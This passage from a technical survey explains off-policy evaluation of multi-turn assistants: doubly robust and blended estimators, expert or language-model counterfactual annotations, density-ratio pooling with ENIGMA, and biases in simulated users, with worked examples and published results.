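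Jiang and Li bound this bias by the product of the largest error in the response probabilities, the largest predicted value and the number of turns. In their test on records of emails to potential donors, the variant was the most accurate estimator when given a nearly perfect model of how donors' circumstances changed and a poor model of donations. With an assistant, the situation is usually reversed, because whether a case ended as "solved" is easy to record but the user's next message is hard to predict. The variant then relies on the less trustworthy model.

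### Weighted and blended estimates

Thomas and Brunskill keep the ordinary correction but normalise its weights. They first rewrite the estimate without the recursion:

V_WDR = (1/n) · Σ_i V̂(h_1^(i)) + Σ_i Σ_t w_t^(i) · [r_t^(i) − Q̂(h_t^(i), y_t^(i)) + V̂(h_{t+1}^(i))]

In this form, each bracket measures how much better or worse one turn went than the model predicted. Setting w_t^(i) to ρ_{1:t}^(i) / n gives Jiang and Li's estimator. Thomas and Brunskill instead divide each cumulative weight by the sum of the weights at that turn, as in self-normalised importance sampling, and their estimator has the same bias in small logs.

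Normalising helps most when the model is poor. In a large log of the order example, it lowers the variance from 1.48 to 0.37 for the model that predicts 0.5 everywhere, and from 0.46 to 0.27 for the model that ignores the first reply. With the exact model, the variance stays at 0.254.

In Thomas and Brunskill's simulations, the weighted version had the lowest error of all the estimators that used importance weights throughout, though the model alone sometimes had lower error. If the model is right, the correction only adds noise, because even an exact model can't predict which of several possible answers a user will give. The bracketed terms are therefore rarely zero, and large weights magnify them.

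They therefore proposed a blend called MAGIC. It computes a series of estimates that switch from importance weights to the model at different turns, ranging from one that uses only the model to one that uses importance weights for the whole session. MAGIC then averages these estimates, weighting them to minimize the estimated mean squared error of the result. In the order example, an estimate that uses an importance weight for only the first reply and an exact model after that has a variance of 0.074.

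MAGIC chooses the mix based on how biased each estimate appears to be, measured as its distance outside a confidence interval around the fully weighted estimate. In a small log the interval is wide, so MAGIC relies on the model, and it shifts toward the weights as the interval narrows. In a simulation where the model was unreliable early in each session and accurate later, MAGIC had lower error than both the model and the fully weighted estimate.

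For conversations, the interval is MAGIC's weak point. If the log contains none of the replies the new assistant prefers, the fully weighted estimate can be wrong and still have a narrow interval, as in the earlier log where every session opened with B. MAGIC would then treat a correct model as biased. If the interval is very wide, it provides no evidence against a bad model.

These methods work with any value model. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combined each of its value-prediction methods with the doubly robust, weighted and blended estimators, for 21 combinations. When the weights are too small to correct the value model's errors, the choice of value model matters at least as much as the choice of estimator.

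### Asking people about replies that nobody sent

If the log has no user responses to a reply, an analyst can ask an expert what would probably have happened. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes this for medicine, where a doctor could judge how a patient would have done on a different treatment. For the shop, an experienced support agent could read a session that opened with B and, without inventing a user turn, give a numerical estimate of the chance that the case would have been solved if the assistant had sent A.

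Adding these judgements to the log as extra sessions biases the estimate. In Tang and Wiens's example, two situations are equally common, and one always earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, so every policy has a value of 0.5. If an expert annotates only the situation that earns 1, the enlarged log contains it twice and the other only once, and the estimate rises to 2/3.

Their solution is to divide the weight of each logged case between what happened and what the expert predicted. If the expert has annotated every alternative reply, the simplest version for whole sessions is

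V_ann(t) = π_e(y_t | h_t) · [r_t + V_ann(t+1)] + Σ_{y ≠ y_t} π_e(y | h_t) · g_t(y)

where g_t(y) is the expert's prediction for reply y. The logged continuation still follows only the logged reply, and no multiplier exceeds 1. With perfect annotations, the variance in the order example is about 0.009, far below the lower bound of 0.254. This is possible because the annotations bring in information that the log doesn't contain. In effect, the experts have already been told most of the answer.

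For a session, g_t(y) has to predict the total reward if the new assistant also writes all later replies. An expert who knows only the old assistant will probably predict how the old one would have continued. In the order example, such annotations would lower the estimate from 0.88 to 0.56. Every new version of the assistant would also need its own annotations.

Tang and Wiens measured this effect in a simulator of sepsis patients, which also generated the annotations, using 50 logs of 1,000 patients each:

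| Method | Typical error in the value |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling without annotations | 0.113 |
| Annotations added as extra cases | 0.128 |
| Divided weights, annotations for the new policy | 0.013 |
| Divided weights, annotations for the old policy | 0.070 |
| The same, with an estimated adjustment for the new policy | 0.028 |

Annotations about the wrong policy were still better than none, and adjusting them with a model fitted to the log removed more than half of the remaining error. Human experts would also make other mistakes.

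Later work has focused on such mistakes, but only for single decisions. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares using annotations to train the value model with using them in the correction. If the probabilities are known and the log has overlap, biased annotations in the value model leave the estimate unbiased, because real outcomes still correct the model's errors. Using biased annotations in the correction biases the estimate, because the expert's errors then count as real outcomes.

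In the single-turn version of the order example, the true rate of giving the number is 0.76. If experts think that 95% of users would give it after A, when the true figure is 90%, dividing the weights equally between logged answers and annotations gives an estimate of 0.79. Using the annotations only in the value model gives 0.76 on average, because the logged answers correct the experts' error. This correction is impossible if the old assistant never sent A, because the log then has no real answers to A.

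Annotations are also expensive. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which ones are worth buying when they go into the value model. Looking at one reply on its own, the first annotation helps if

ε² ≤ (1 − π_b) · [(m + 1) · σ² / m − Δ]

where ε is the annotator's bias, m the number of logged outcomes for that reply used to train the model, σ² the variance of real outcomes, and Δ how much more the annotations vary than real outcomes do.

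If ten logged users received A and annotations vary as much as real answers, the first annotation helps even if the annotator is off by up to 28 percentage points. Further annotations keep helping indefinitely only if the annotator is off by six points or less. An annotator who is off by 20 points is worth roughly one annotation. In two simulated tests, one with language models as annotators, a method that chooses annotations based on this analysis reduced the mean squared error by 21% and 11% compared with using no annotations.

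In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used language models, which are cheaper than experts, to predict patients' blood potassium and sodium levels after different doses. A fixed formula then turned each predicted level into a reward. These annotations helped most when the old and new policies differed greatly, and each additional annotation tended to help less. The study used only the value model, without importance weights, so real outcomes could not correct the language models' errors.

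Blood chemistry is a favourable case because it involves one decision, one measurement a few hours later and well-understood effects. To annotate the first reply of a conversation, a language model would have to predict the user's next message, the new assistant's response and every later turn in the session.

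## Estimators that pool different conversation histories

When an estimator multiplies ratios, every earlier reply affects a session's weight, including replies that no longer matter. For example, once a customer has given the order number, the shop can look up the order regardless of which replies came before. Density-ratio estimators therefore replace the product of earlier ratios with a single ratio of how often the two policies bring users to the current situation.

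Let s_t be a summary of the conversation before reply t, called a state, and let d_π(s_t) be the probability of reaching it under policy π. The estimator is

V_pool = (1/n) · Σ_i Σ_t w(s_t^(i)) · ρ_t^(i) · r_t^(i), where w(s_t) = d_{π_e}(s_t) / d_{π_b}(s_t)

The current reply keeps its own ratio ρ_t, and w(s_t) stands in for all the earlier ones.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gain with an agent that walks around a circle. The logging policy steps clockwise 80% of the time, and the target policy steps counterclockwise 80% of the time. After 20 steps, the squared cumulative weight averages about 17 billion. But in the long run both policies visit every place on the circle equally often, so w is 1 everywhere. That leaves only the ratio for the latest step, and its square averages 3.25. In a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 states, the paper's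 estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the target policy.

The walker and the taxi keep returning to the same places, but a conversation never returns to an earlier state because its transcript only gets longer.

### From full transcripts to pooled answers

If the state is the whole transcript, the user terms in w(h_t) cancel as before, leaving w(h_t) = ρ_{1:t−1}. The estimator then reduces to per-decision importance sampling and has the same variance.

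*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves more generally that the density ratio of a state and reply is the average cumulative weight of all the logged histories that lead there. If only one history leads to each state, there is nothing to average. The variance can therefore fall only if the analyst treats different histories as the same state.

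In the order example, the analyst can pool histories by the user's answer. Users who gave the number make up 34% of the log. Of the whole log, 18% received A, with ratio 4, and then gave the number, while 16% received B, with ratio 0.25, and then gave it. The average ratio among them is

(0.18 × 4 + 0.16 × 0.25) / 0.34 = 0.76 / 0.34 ≈ 2.24

For users who complained, it is 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36. Here is how the choice of state affects the estimate:

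| State before the second reply | w | Estimate | Variance per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 4 after A, 0.25 after B | 0.88 | 5.37 |
| User's answer only | 2.24 after a number, 0.36 after a complaint | 0.88 | 2.71 |
| The same for everyone | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Pooling conversations by the answer halves the variance and still gives the correct value. Pooling all conversations is equivalent to dropping the first ratio, so it gives the value of the hybrid assistant, which opens like the old one and then replies like the new one.

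The variance of 2.71 applies only if the analyst knows both pooled ratios. Estimating them from the same log, by averaging the first-reply ratios as above, raises the variance to 3.97. Self-normalising then lowers it to 0.17, compared with 0.37 without pooling. The 0.17 is below the previous section's lower limit of 0.254, which applies only when no two histories are treated as the same.

Pooling with exact ratios can't increase the variance if the only reward comes at the end of the session, but it can if there are rewards along the way, because the weighted rewards of different turns may vary together. In one two-step example from the 2019 analysis by Liu and colleagues, the variance rises from 0.27 with per-decision weights to 0.32 with exact state ratios. Over many steps, pooling usually gives lower variance. The variance of trajectory-wise importance sampling grows exponentially with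 the number of steps, while under suitable conditions the pooled estimator's variance grows only with the square of that number.

### What the pooled state leaves out

Pooling assumes that later user turns and rewards depend on the past only through the pooled state:

P(r_t, s_{t+1} | h_t, y_t) = P(r_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, y_t)

This is the Markov property, which importance sampling with full histories doesn't require. The order example satisfies it because success depends only on the user's answer and the second reply.

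Now suppose the link in reply B leads to a page with an invoice number, which some users mistake for the order number. Looking up the order then works half the time after B and still works every time after A. The target policy's true value falls from 0.88 to 0.86, but the pooled estimate converges to about 0.70.

The error comes from the mix of users. In the log, 47% of the users who gave a number had received B, but with the new assistant only 5% would have. Pooling gives both groups the same weight, so the estimator uses the log's average success rate for lookups, which is 76%, instead of the 97% that the new assistant would achieve:

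0.76 × 0.765 + 0.24 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70

The pooled estimate can also be too high. If lookups failed half the time after A instead of after B, the true value would be 0.52 and the pooled estimate would be 0.68.

The usual checks don't reveal this. The weights still average 1, and the effective sample size rises from 15% of the log to 28%, so the estimate looks more trustworthy. Comparing lookups after A with lookups after B would reveal the problem. In 1,000 sessions, there would be about 90 lookups after A, all successful, and 80 after B, half of them failures. With real conversations, the analyst can make such comparisons only for differences they have thought of and have enough data on. Hidden user goals also become a problem again, because a pooled state may combine histories that point to different goals.

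*Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also requires the target policy to choose its next reply in the same way for all the histories in a state. A program that chooses among a few options based on recorded fields can meet this condition exactly. An assistant that reads the whole transcript generally can't, unless the state keeps everything in the transcript that affects its replies.

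Hao and colleagues show that if both conditions hold, merging states further generally lowers the error of both value models and weighted estimators. They warn of a large bias if the Markov property fails. They tested pooling on four simulated games and control problems, and fitted Q evaluation did better with pooled states than with the original ones in all four. Two of these problems suited pooling unusually well because the researchers had added almost 300 irrelevant variables for it to remove, whereas nobody knows in advance which details of a conversation are irrelevant.

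An analyst can reduce this bias by adding a value model. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) combines a value model with the density ratio. As in earlier doubly robust estimators, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it disappears if either the ratio or the value model is exact. In the invoice example, a value model that takes the first reply into account would restore the estimate to 0.86. One that pools histories in the same way as the ratio would leave it at 0.70, because both would be wrong about the same users.

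### Finding the weights without the logging probabilities

Averaging cumulative weights requires the logging policy's probabilities. Another way to find the weights is to make the weighted log consistent with the target policy, one turn at a time. Take 1,000 logged sessions from the original order example, in exactly the expected proportions:

1. The target policy opens with A 80% of the time, so sessions that open with A need a total weight of 800. The log has 200 of them, so each gets a weight of 4. Each of the 800 sessions that open with B gets 0.25.
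2. The number followed A in 180 sessions and B in 160. Their total weight is 180 × 4 + 160 × 0.25 = 760. For complaints the total is 240.
3. After a number, the target policy always looks up the order. The log has 170 sessions in which the old assistant did so, and they share the 760, or 4.47 each. The 330 sessions with an escalation after a complaint share the 240, or 0.73 each.

Multiplying these weights by the expected rewards gives 760 + 120 = 880, or 0.88 per session. The analyst had to count the logged replies and know what the target policy would do, but did not use the old assistant's probabilities. Overlap is still necessary, because if the old assistant had never sent A, there would be no sessions to which the weight of 800 could be assigned.

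Free text makes counting impossible, so researchers train two models against each other. One produces the weights, and the other is a test function adjusted to find situations where the weight flowing in doesn't match the weight flowing out. The 2018 method of Liu and colleagues works this way, although it still uses the ratio of each single reply. They prove that the error in the estimated value equals the mismatch measured with the true value function as the test. The estimate is therefore accurate if the test functions include the true value function and the mismatch is small for all of them, even if some weights are wrong. The proof assumes a valid state, so it doesn't rule out the invoice error.

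### ENIGMA

Jiang and colleagues applied this approach to conversations in a method called ENIGMA. It uses DICE, a later family of estimators that don't need the logging policy's probabilities even for single replies. This suits logs from several assistants or from people.

DICE requires a process that never ends, so sessions have to be joined end to end. Joining them directly would give an average reward per turn that depends on how long sessions last. Suppose a target policy produces a failed session (reward 0) with probability 0.2 and a successful one (reward 1) with probability 0.8, so its value is 0.8. If failures take ten turns and successes two, the average reward per turn is 0.8 / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) ≈ 0.22. With the lengths swapped, it is about 0.10. ENIGMA therefore pads every session with dummy turns to the same length T_max before starting the next one. The average reward per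 turn is then V(π_e) / T_max, and multiplying by T_max recovers the value.

To find the weights, ENIGMA uses the condition

E[ζ(h, y) · (ν(h′, y′) − ν(h, y))] = 0 for every test function ν

where the average is over the padded log, ζ is the weight, y is a logged reply, h′ is the history after the user answered it, and y′ is a new reply that the target policy writes to h′. This isn't splicing, because the new reply comes last and ENIGMA only scores it. Jiang and colleagues also configure the network so that no later message in the transcript can take the new reply into account.

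The state h is the whole conversation so far, so with exact weights ENIGMA would have the same problem as importance sampling. Each complete session would get its cumulative weight, and ENIGMA's last step, which divides by the total, would give the self-normalised estimator. But ENIGMA approximates the weights, using RoBERTa for both ζ and ν. RoBERTa is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text to represent it as numbers. Conversations with similar representations tend to get similar weights, so the encoder pools histories without anyone specifying which ones belong together.

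Jiang and colleagues tested ENIGMA on two kinds of conversation. For AirDialog, a flight-booking task, 20 people each held five conversations with each of 24 booking agents, which makes 2,400 in total. For ConvAI2, a chit-chat task, they used existing human ratings of 29 chatbots on ten measures, such as fluency and interest. They estimated each system's scores only from conversations with the other systems. The table shows average Pearson correlations with the human scores:

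| Method | Booking, all agents | Booking, better agents only | Chit-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Self-play | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| BERTscore | – | – | 0.54 |
| BLEU | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Perplexity | 0.00 | −0.05 | – |

In self-play, a model plays the user. BLEU, BERTscore and perplexity are static metrics, which score single replies in fixed conversations. BLEU and BERTscore compare the replies with reference replies, and perplexity measures how well the system predicts text. Self-play could identify the very bad booking agents but did not reliably distinguish between the good ones.

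Jiang and colleagues also tested ENIGMA on two booking agents with parts of the method removed. Without the pre-trained encoder, the estimates were less stable and less accurate. Without the final division by the total weight, they did not approach the true scores. An alternative method, which fitted a value model, gave estimates that stayed at zero. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward before the end of a session.

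### How similar the logged systems were

The correlations depend on logs from systems that behaved much like the one under evaluation. Jiang and colleagues chose such logs because no method works when the density ratio is too large. They advise against using the original AirDialog conversations between people, in which human agents almost always booked the right ticket and so made few of the mistakes that a weaker agent would make.

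Some of the 29 chatbots differed only slightly in how they chose their words. In a harder test, Jiang and colleagues removed every conversation in which all the logged replies were nearly the same as those the evaluated chatbot would have given. ENIGMA's average correlation dropped from 0.97 to 0.65, compared with 0.36 for self-play on the same conversations. Randomly reducing the log to a tenth of its size lowered ENIGMA's correlation to 0.73.

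The booking test had no such harder version. Most agents had learned standard phrases, so removing the overlapping conversations would have left too little data for a reasonable estimate. The users were also unusually uniform, since they were PhD students told to keep a similar tone. The software offered them ready-made messages, such as one stating their travel dates, although they could also write their own. Pooling is easier when users say the same things in the same words, so real customers would be a harder test.

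### What the encoder has to keep

An encoder that pools histories can give a correct estimate only if it preserves everything that affects the reward, the user's later messages, or the target policy's choice of replies. In the invoice example, this includes which opening came before the number. An encoder that kept only the latest message would lose that information, and an encoder that treated both openings as polite replies to a missing parcel might lose it too.

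Similarity in general meaning is not enough to justify pooling two histories, since a single "not" can change everything that follows. In their 2026 work on agents, Liu and colleagues therefore train their encoder on what happened next in the log. ENIGMA also adjusts RoBERTa during training, so it doesn't rely on general similarity alone. But training can only teach an encoder distinctions that occur often enough in the log.

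Developers can also add information to the state. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) evaluates booking systems with a value model that summarises the conversation with a recurrent network. It adds the user's goal to the state, which the evaluator can see but the booking system can't. The goal makes it more plausible that the summary predicts what the user will do next. Like fitted Q evaluation, the method keeps the logged history and replaces only the current reply.

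ENIGMA's high correlations don't establish that its values are unbiased. Take the invoice example again, and policies that differ only in how often they open with A:

| Probability of opening with A | True value | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 (as in the log) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 (the target policy) | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The correlation between the last two columns is exactly 1, so the estimates rank the policies correctly. But the estimate for the best policy is 0.21 too low, and the estimated gap between the best and worst policies is less than half the true gap. A company could use these estimates to choose between the policies, but not to decide whether the improvement justifies the cost of switching.

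Jiang and colleagues do have some evidence about absolute values. They plotted ENIGMA's estimates for a few systems, from the best to the worst, and the estimates approached the true scores during training. However, ENIGMA was less accurate for chatbots with very high or very low ratings, and they suspect that the log had too few conversations with such ratings. This inaccuracy matters most for a new assistant that is better than all the old ones. Before relying on a pooled estimator, a company could repeat the leave-one-out test on its own past assistants and look at the errors in points instead of the correlation.

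### Little evidence from current language models

Jiang and colleagues ran their tests in 2021 on systems far simpler than today's assistants. More recent studies leave the question of pooling mostly unanswered. *OTROPE* covers only single replies, so it has no histories to pool.

The 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer, with language-model agents that shop online, answer questions by searching, or carry out tasks in simulated worlds. Over whole sessions, the probability ratios between the old and new agents spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They scored several older estimators on how well they ranked the agents, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Importance sampling averaged −0.61, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and fitted Q evaluation 0.10. Self-normalised importance sampling reached 0.48, but partly because some weights were too small for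 the computer to represent, which produced ties. Five of the six comparisons involved only five versions of an agent, so the exact figures mean little. The study didn't include a density-ratio estimator, though an online shop might have been a good place to try one, since an agent can return to the same page by different routes.

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of these ratios across the sciences, lists two open theoretical problems that apply directly to conversations. The first is what researchers can learn from a log about the ratio for a single turn when they don't know how users respond. The second is how the length of a text sequence affects how quickly estimates of the ratio for the whole sequence improve with more data.

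## Simulated user turns in place of the missing ones

If the log lacks the user's answer to a new reply, a language model can write one. The new assistant talks to this simulated user, and the average reward over many such sessions estimates the new assistant's value. The simulated user reads each reply before writing its next message, so this isn't splicing. The analyst doesn't need importance ratios or the logging policy's probabilities.

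Simulation replaces the user response distribution T with a model of it, T̂. A simulated session with two replies has probability

P_sim(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2) = p(x_1) · π_e(y_1 | h_1) · T̂(x_2 | h_1, y_1) · π_e(y_2 | h_2)

The opening messages can still come from the log.

### Answers to replies that nobody received

Simulation doesn't require overlap, but T̂ has to be accurate for the replies the new assistant gives, including replies that no logged user ever received. If the shop's old assistant had never sent A, the problem would be visible in importance sampling, because the average weight would be 0.2 instead of 1. A simulator would answer A as fluently as B. The log would be compatible with any value from 0.52 to 0.92, and where the simulator's estimate fell in that range would depend on what the language model had learned elsewhere about customers.

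Suppose the simulator is right about everything except that its users give the order number after A with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. Opening with A is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 instead of 0.95, and the estimate is

V_sim(π_e) = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.80

instead of 0.88. As with splicing, more sessions would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

The same simulator comes close for the old assistant, estimating its value at 0.325 when the true value is 0.335. The old assistant sends A in only a fifth of its sessions and often wastes the number when it gets one, so a mistake about A has little effect on the estimate. For the new assistant, the error is eight times as large. A simulator tuned to match the old assistant's success rate therefore provides only weak evidence, through that match, that it will work for the new one.

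### How simulator errors add up

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for simulators that closely resembles their bound on how far histories drift. Let δ_t be the distance between T and T̂ at turn t, averaged over the histories and replies that occur when the new assistant talks to real users. The proof follows the same steps as before, except that the assistant is now the same on both sides and the users differ. Each answer therefore adds at most δ_t to the distance between real and simulated histories, and over K turns this gives

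|V(π_e) − V_sim(π_e)| ≤ R_max · Σ_t (K − t + 1) · δ_t

With a reward at every turn, the limit again grows quadratically with session length. With one reward at the end, the limit is R_max times the sum of the δ_t. In the order example, that sum is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, four times the actual error of 0.08.

This bound is harder to use than the earlier one, because calculating δ_t requires real users' answers to the new assistant's replies, which the log lacks. The earlier bound uses the difference between two assistants, which an analyst can calculate because both are programs. Harmless differences in wording inflate the distance in both bounds.

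The experiments by Wang and colleagues don't measure δ_t for people either. They trained their simulator on 1,860 maths conversations and 16,028 editing conversations in which a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, had played the user. They then tested the finished assistants with the same model as the user. The gains in the earlier section on training therefore suggest that training with a simulator that resembles the test user helps, but they don't show whether the test user resembles a person.

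### Labels taken from finished conversations

By default, a language model simulating users tends to play the same polite customer. Developers who want more variety often take a finished conversation from the log, have a model describe the user's goal, mood and patience, and then tell the simulator to play that person. The later turns reveal a lot about the user, but Tennenholtz and colleagues show that such a description also records how the old assistant treated them. In their example, an annotator marks someone as easily frustrated, although unhelpful answers had caused the frustration. The simulated user then gets angry with a new assistant that has done nothing wrong.

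The example of calm and upset customers from the opening section shows how often this can happen. Suppose the old assistant chooses its replies without knowing who is upset, and an annotator labels everyone who complains as upset. Of every 100 logged users, 66 get that label, but 24 of those 66 are calm people who complained because they received reply B.

Tennenholtz and colleagues give a simple example of a shopping assistant. Users buy item 1 with probability 0.8 if the assistant recommends it, and item 0 with probability 0.2. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of the logged users bought something. An analyst labels each session by whether it ended in a purchase, trains a simulator to behave according to the label, and assigns labels to simulated users at the rate found in the log. A simulated user labeled as a buyer then buys whatever the assistant recommends.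 The new assistant always recommends item 1, so its true success rate is 0.8, but its simulated success rate is still 0.5.

They also derive the general error. For a session τ with label z, the simulated probability divided by the true one is

P_sim(τ) / P(τ) = E_z [ Π_t P_b(z | h_t) / P_b(z | h_t, y_t) ]

where the average is over the labels an annotator might give to τ. The numerator is the probability, in the log, that a session with history h_t ends up with label z. The denominator is the same probability once the assistant's reply is known. For a purchase after item 1, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The ratio is 1 if the replies carry no information about the label. The new assistant's policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side at all, and neither does the quality of the generated text, so a more capable language model would make the same error.

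In the order example, an analyst might label 34% of users as willing to give their order number and 66% as unwilling. Simulated users who follow these labels respond the same way whatever the opening reply says, so the estimate is 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67, the same as the spliced estimate. The only difference is that the simulator writes new messages that fit the conversation, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

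### Why the error can grow with every turn

Even if the label occurs at the right rate, sessions that end with the same label may look different under different assistants. Suppose half of the users make simple requests and half make complicated ones. With the old assistant, simple requests always succeed and complicated ones succeed half the time, so two thirds of the successful sessions are simple. With a stricter new assistant, simple requests succeed half the time and complicated ones a tenth of the time, so five sixths of the successful sessions are simple. A simulator trained on the log and told to produce successful sessions will still make simple requests two thirds of the time.

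The analyst could correct this by giving simple requests a weight of (5/6) / (2/3) = 1.25 and complicated ones a weight of (1/6) / (1/3) = 0.5. These weights have a variance of 0.125. Over a longer session they multiply, and Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if each turn contributes a variance of at least η, the variance after K turns is at least

(1 + η)^K − 1

With η = 0.125, this is 0.80 after five turns and 9.5 after twenty. It holds even for a simulator that has learned the log perfectly.

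The condition on η matters more than the paper suggests. The paper states that testing a different assistant guarantees an η above zero, but its own shopping example is an exception. Once the label specifies that the user will buy, the user's messages are the same with either assistant, so the variance is zero and the whole error comes from how often the label occurs. The theorem also concerns the correction weights. An analyst who simply averages the simulated rewards won't see this variance and will get a biased estimate that may look quite precise.

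### Three remedies

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three changes to how developers train simulators:

- **Use traits fixed before the session.** The simulator can know what the user wants or how experienced they are, but not how the conversation ended.
- **Infer the user's state turn by turn.** Before each message, the simulator writes down the user's current mood, mental effort and intention, using only the conversation so far.
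- **Describe the assistant.** The simulator also reads the assistant's system prompt, so it can learn that a label means different things with different assistants. This needs logs from several assistants.

They tested the last two on people shopping for shoes with 13 assistants that had different personalities. The simulators learned from conversations with nine of the assistants and then talked to the other four, for which real conversations were also available. The largest errors occurred with a very terse assistant:

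| Who played the user | Words per message | Negative sentiment | Refined the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 11.7 | 11.9% | 41.3% |
| Simulator with labels from whole conversations | 25.4 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| The same, with the assistant's prompt | 13.2 | 16.4% | 32.6% |
| Simulator with turn-by-turn states | 14.1 | 18.2% | 24.8% |
| The same, with the assistant's prompt | 11.8 | 12.2% | 40.9% |

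The last simulator is impressively close. However, real users can't see the system prompt and T depends only on the conversation, so a simulator that had learned T properly would gain nothing from reading the prompt. The large improvement from the fourth row to the fifth therefore suggests that turn-by-turn states remove the look-ahead, but that answers to unfamiliar replies remain hard to predict. The four assistants were also fairly close to the training data, since they were new personalities in a familiar shop.

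On WildChat the results are less convincing. Real conversations had 4.3 user turns on average, compared with 7.4 for simulators trained with summaries of whole conversations and 4.8 for those trained with turn-by-turn states. However, 21.1% of the conversations simulated with turn-by-turn states contained highly detailed requests, compared with 11.5% of the real ones and 24.5% of those simulated with whole-conversation summaries. Users refined their requests in 30.2% of the conversations with turn-by-turn states and in 48.4% of the real ones. The method mostly fixed the length, although Tennenholtz and colleagues say it resolves these distortions.

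They also measured the variance of the correction weights in the shoe-shopping conversations, using classifiers trained on real sessions. Between two turns and five, it rose from 0.24 to 5.14 for the standard simulator, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 with turn-by-turn states and the assistant's prompt. That comparison is somewhat unfair because they define the weights differently for turn-by-turn states, which makes the weights 1 in theory.

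A company that still wants to know how its assistant copes with difficult customers can give the simulator a starting mood and a rule for how that mood changes, such as losing patience quickly after misunderstandings. Tennenholtz and colleagues compared this with telling the simulator that the user ends up frustrated. The fixed ending produced frustration in 75% to 78% of conversations with each of the four assistants. With the low-patience rule, frustration ranged from 9.8% with an empathetic assistant to 38.6% with a dry, long-winded one, which made it possible to distinguish the assistants. Real users became frustrated in 8% to 13% of conversations, so the 38.6% describes a chosen kind of user, not the assistant's average customer.

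### Facts that are safe to use

A fact about the user is safe if the assistant's replies could not have influenced it. Safe facts include the opening message, the shop's own records of what the customer ordered, the account's language setting, and anything that happened in earlier sessions. In a study with assigned tasks, the task is also safe. Formally, a label z is safe if P_b(z | h_t, y_t) = P_b(z | h_t) at every turn.

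Goals are trickier because the customer wanted the parcel before the conversation started, but an annotator who reads the goal from later turns will find it only if the customer mentioned it. Suppose an analyst builds simulated customers from the 340 of 1,000 logged sessions that contain an order number. With the calm and upset customers from before, 260 of those 340 are calm, so the simulated population is 76% calm instead of 50%. Even if the simulator predicts perfectly how each type responds, the estimate rises from 0.88 to 0.91. Taking the order numbers from the shop's database would avoid this, because every customer has one whether or not they typed it.

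A goal can also change during the session. Someone who came to return a pair of shoes may exchange them instead because the assistant suggested it. A goal inferred from the log, such as "wanted to exchange the shoes", is then partly a result of the old assistant's reply.

A user's traits can still reveal later turns if the annotator reads the whole conversation to identify them. Tennenholtz and colleagues used cognitive profiles made this way, which covered traits such as expertise and how clear the user's goal was. The resulting WildChat conversations averaged 5.2 turns, and 14.1% contained highly detailed requests. This is closer to real users than the results from full summaries, which were 7.4 turns and 24.5%. But because the annotator saw the whole conversation, it isn't a clean test of traits fixed in advance.

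### How simulated users differ from real ones

The clearest comparisons use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant with access to a company's systems helps customers of a shop or an airline. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 language-model simulators, with the same assistant throughout. Compared with the people, the simulated users varied less, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. The models the study tested as judges also often rated the assistant more favourably than people did.

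This cooperation changes the results a lot. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench. When Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, it succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time. Two small Qwen models without special training made the tasks too hard, lowering success by 15 to 16 points. Simulators trained for the role were all within 10.3 points of the result with people, which is an improvement, but ten points is still more than many new versions of an assistant gain.

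An error of 20 points would not affect the choice between assistants if it were the same for each, but a cooperative simulator's error probably differs between them. Suppose simulated customers give their order number with probability 0.9 after either opening, because they volunteer information that real customers would give only when asked. Opening with A or B would then get an estimated value of 0.95. With real users the values are 0.95 for A and 0.6 for B, so the simulator hides the benefit of asking a good question, just as splicing does.

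Changing only the user's manner can change the estimate by as much as changing the assistant. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, searched for conversational tactics that made an assistant fail while the user kept the same goal and still provided the necessary information. On 50 shop tasks from τ-bench, the success rate of Kimi K2.6 fell from 55% to 27%, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 59% to 38%. These simulated users were deliberately awkward, so the results don't show how assistants perform with average users. The task description doesn't specify how awkward a realistic user should be, so a simulator's designer has to learn that from real conversations.

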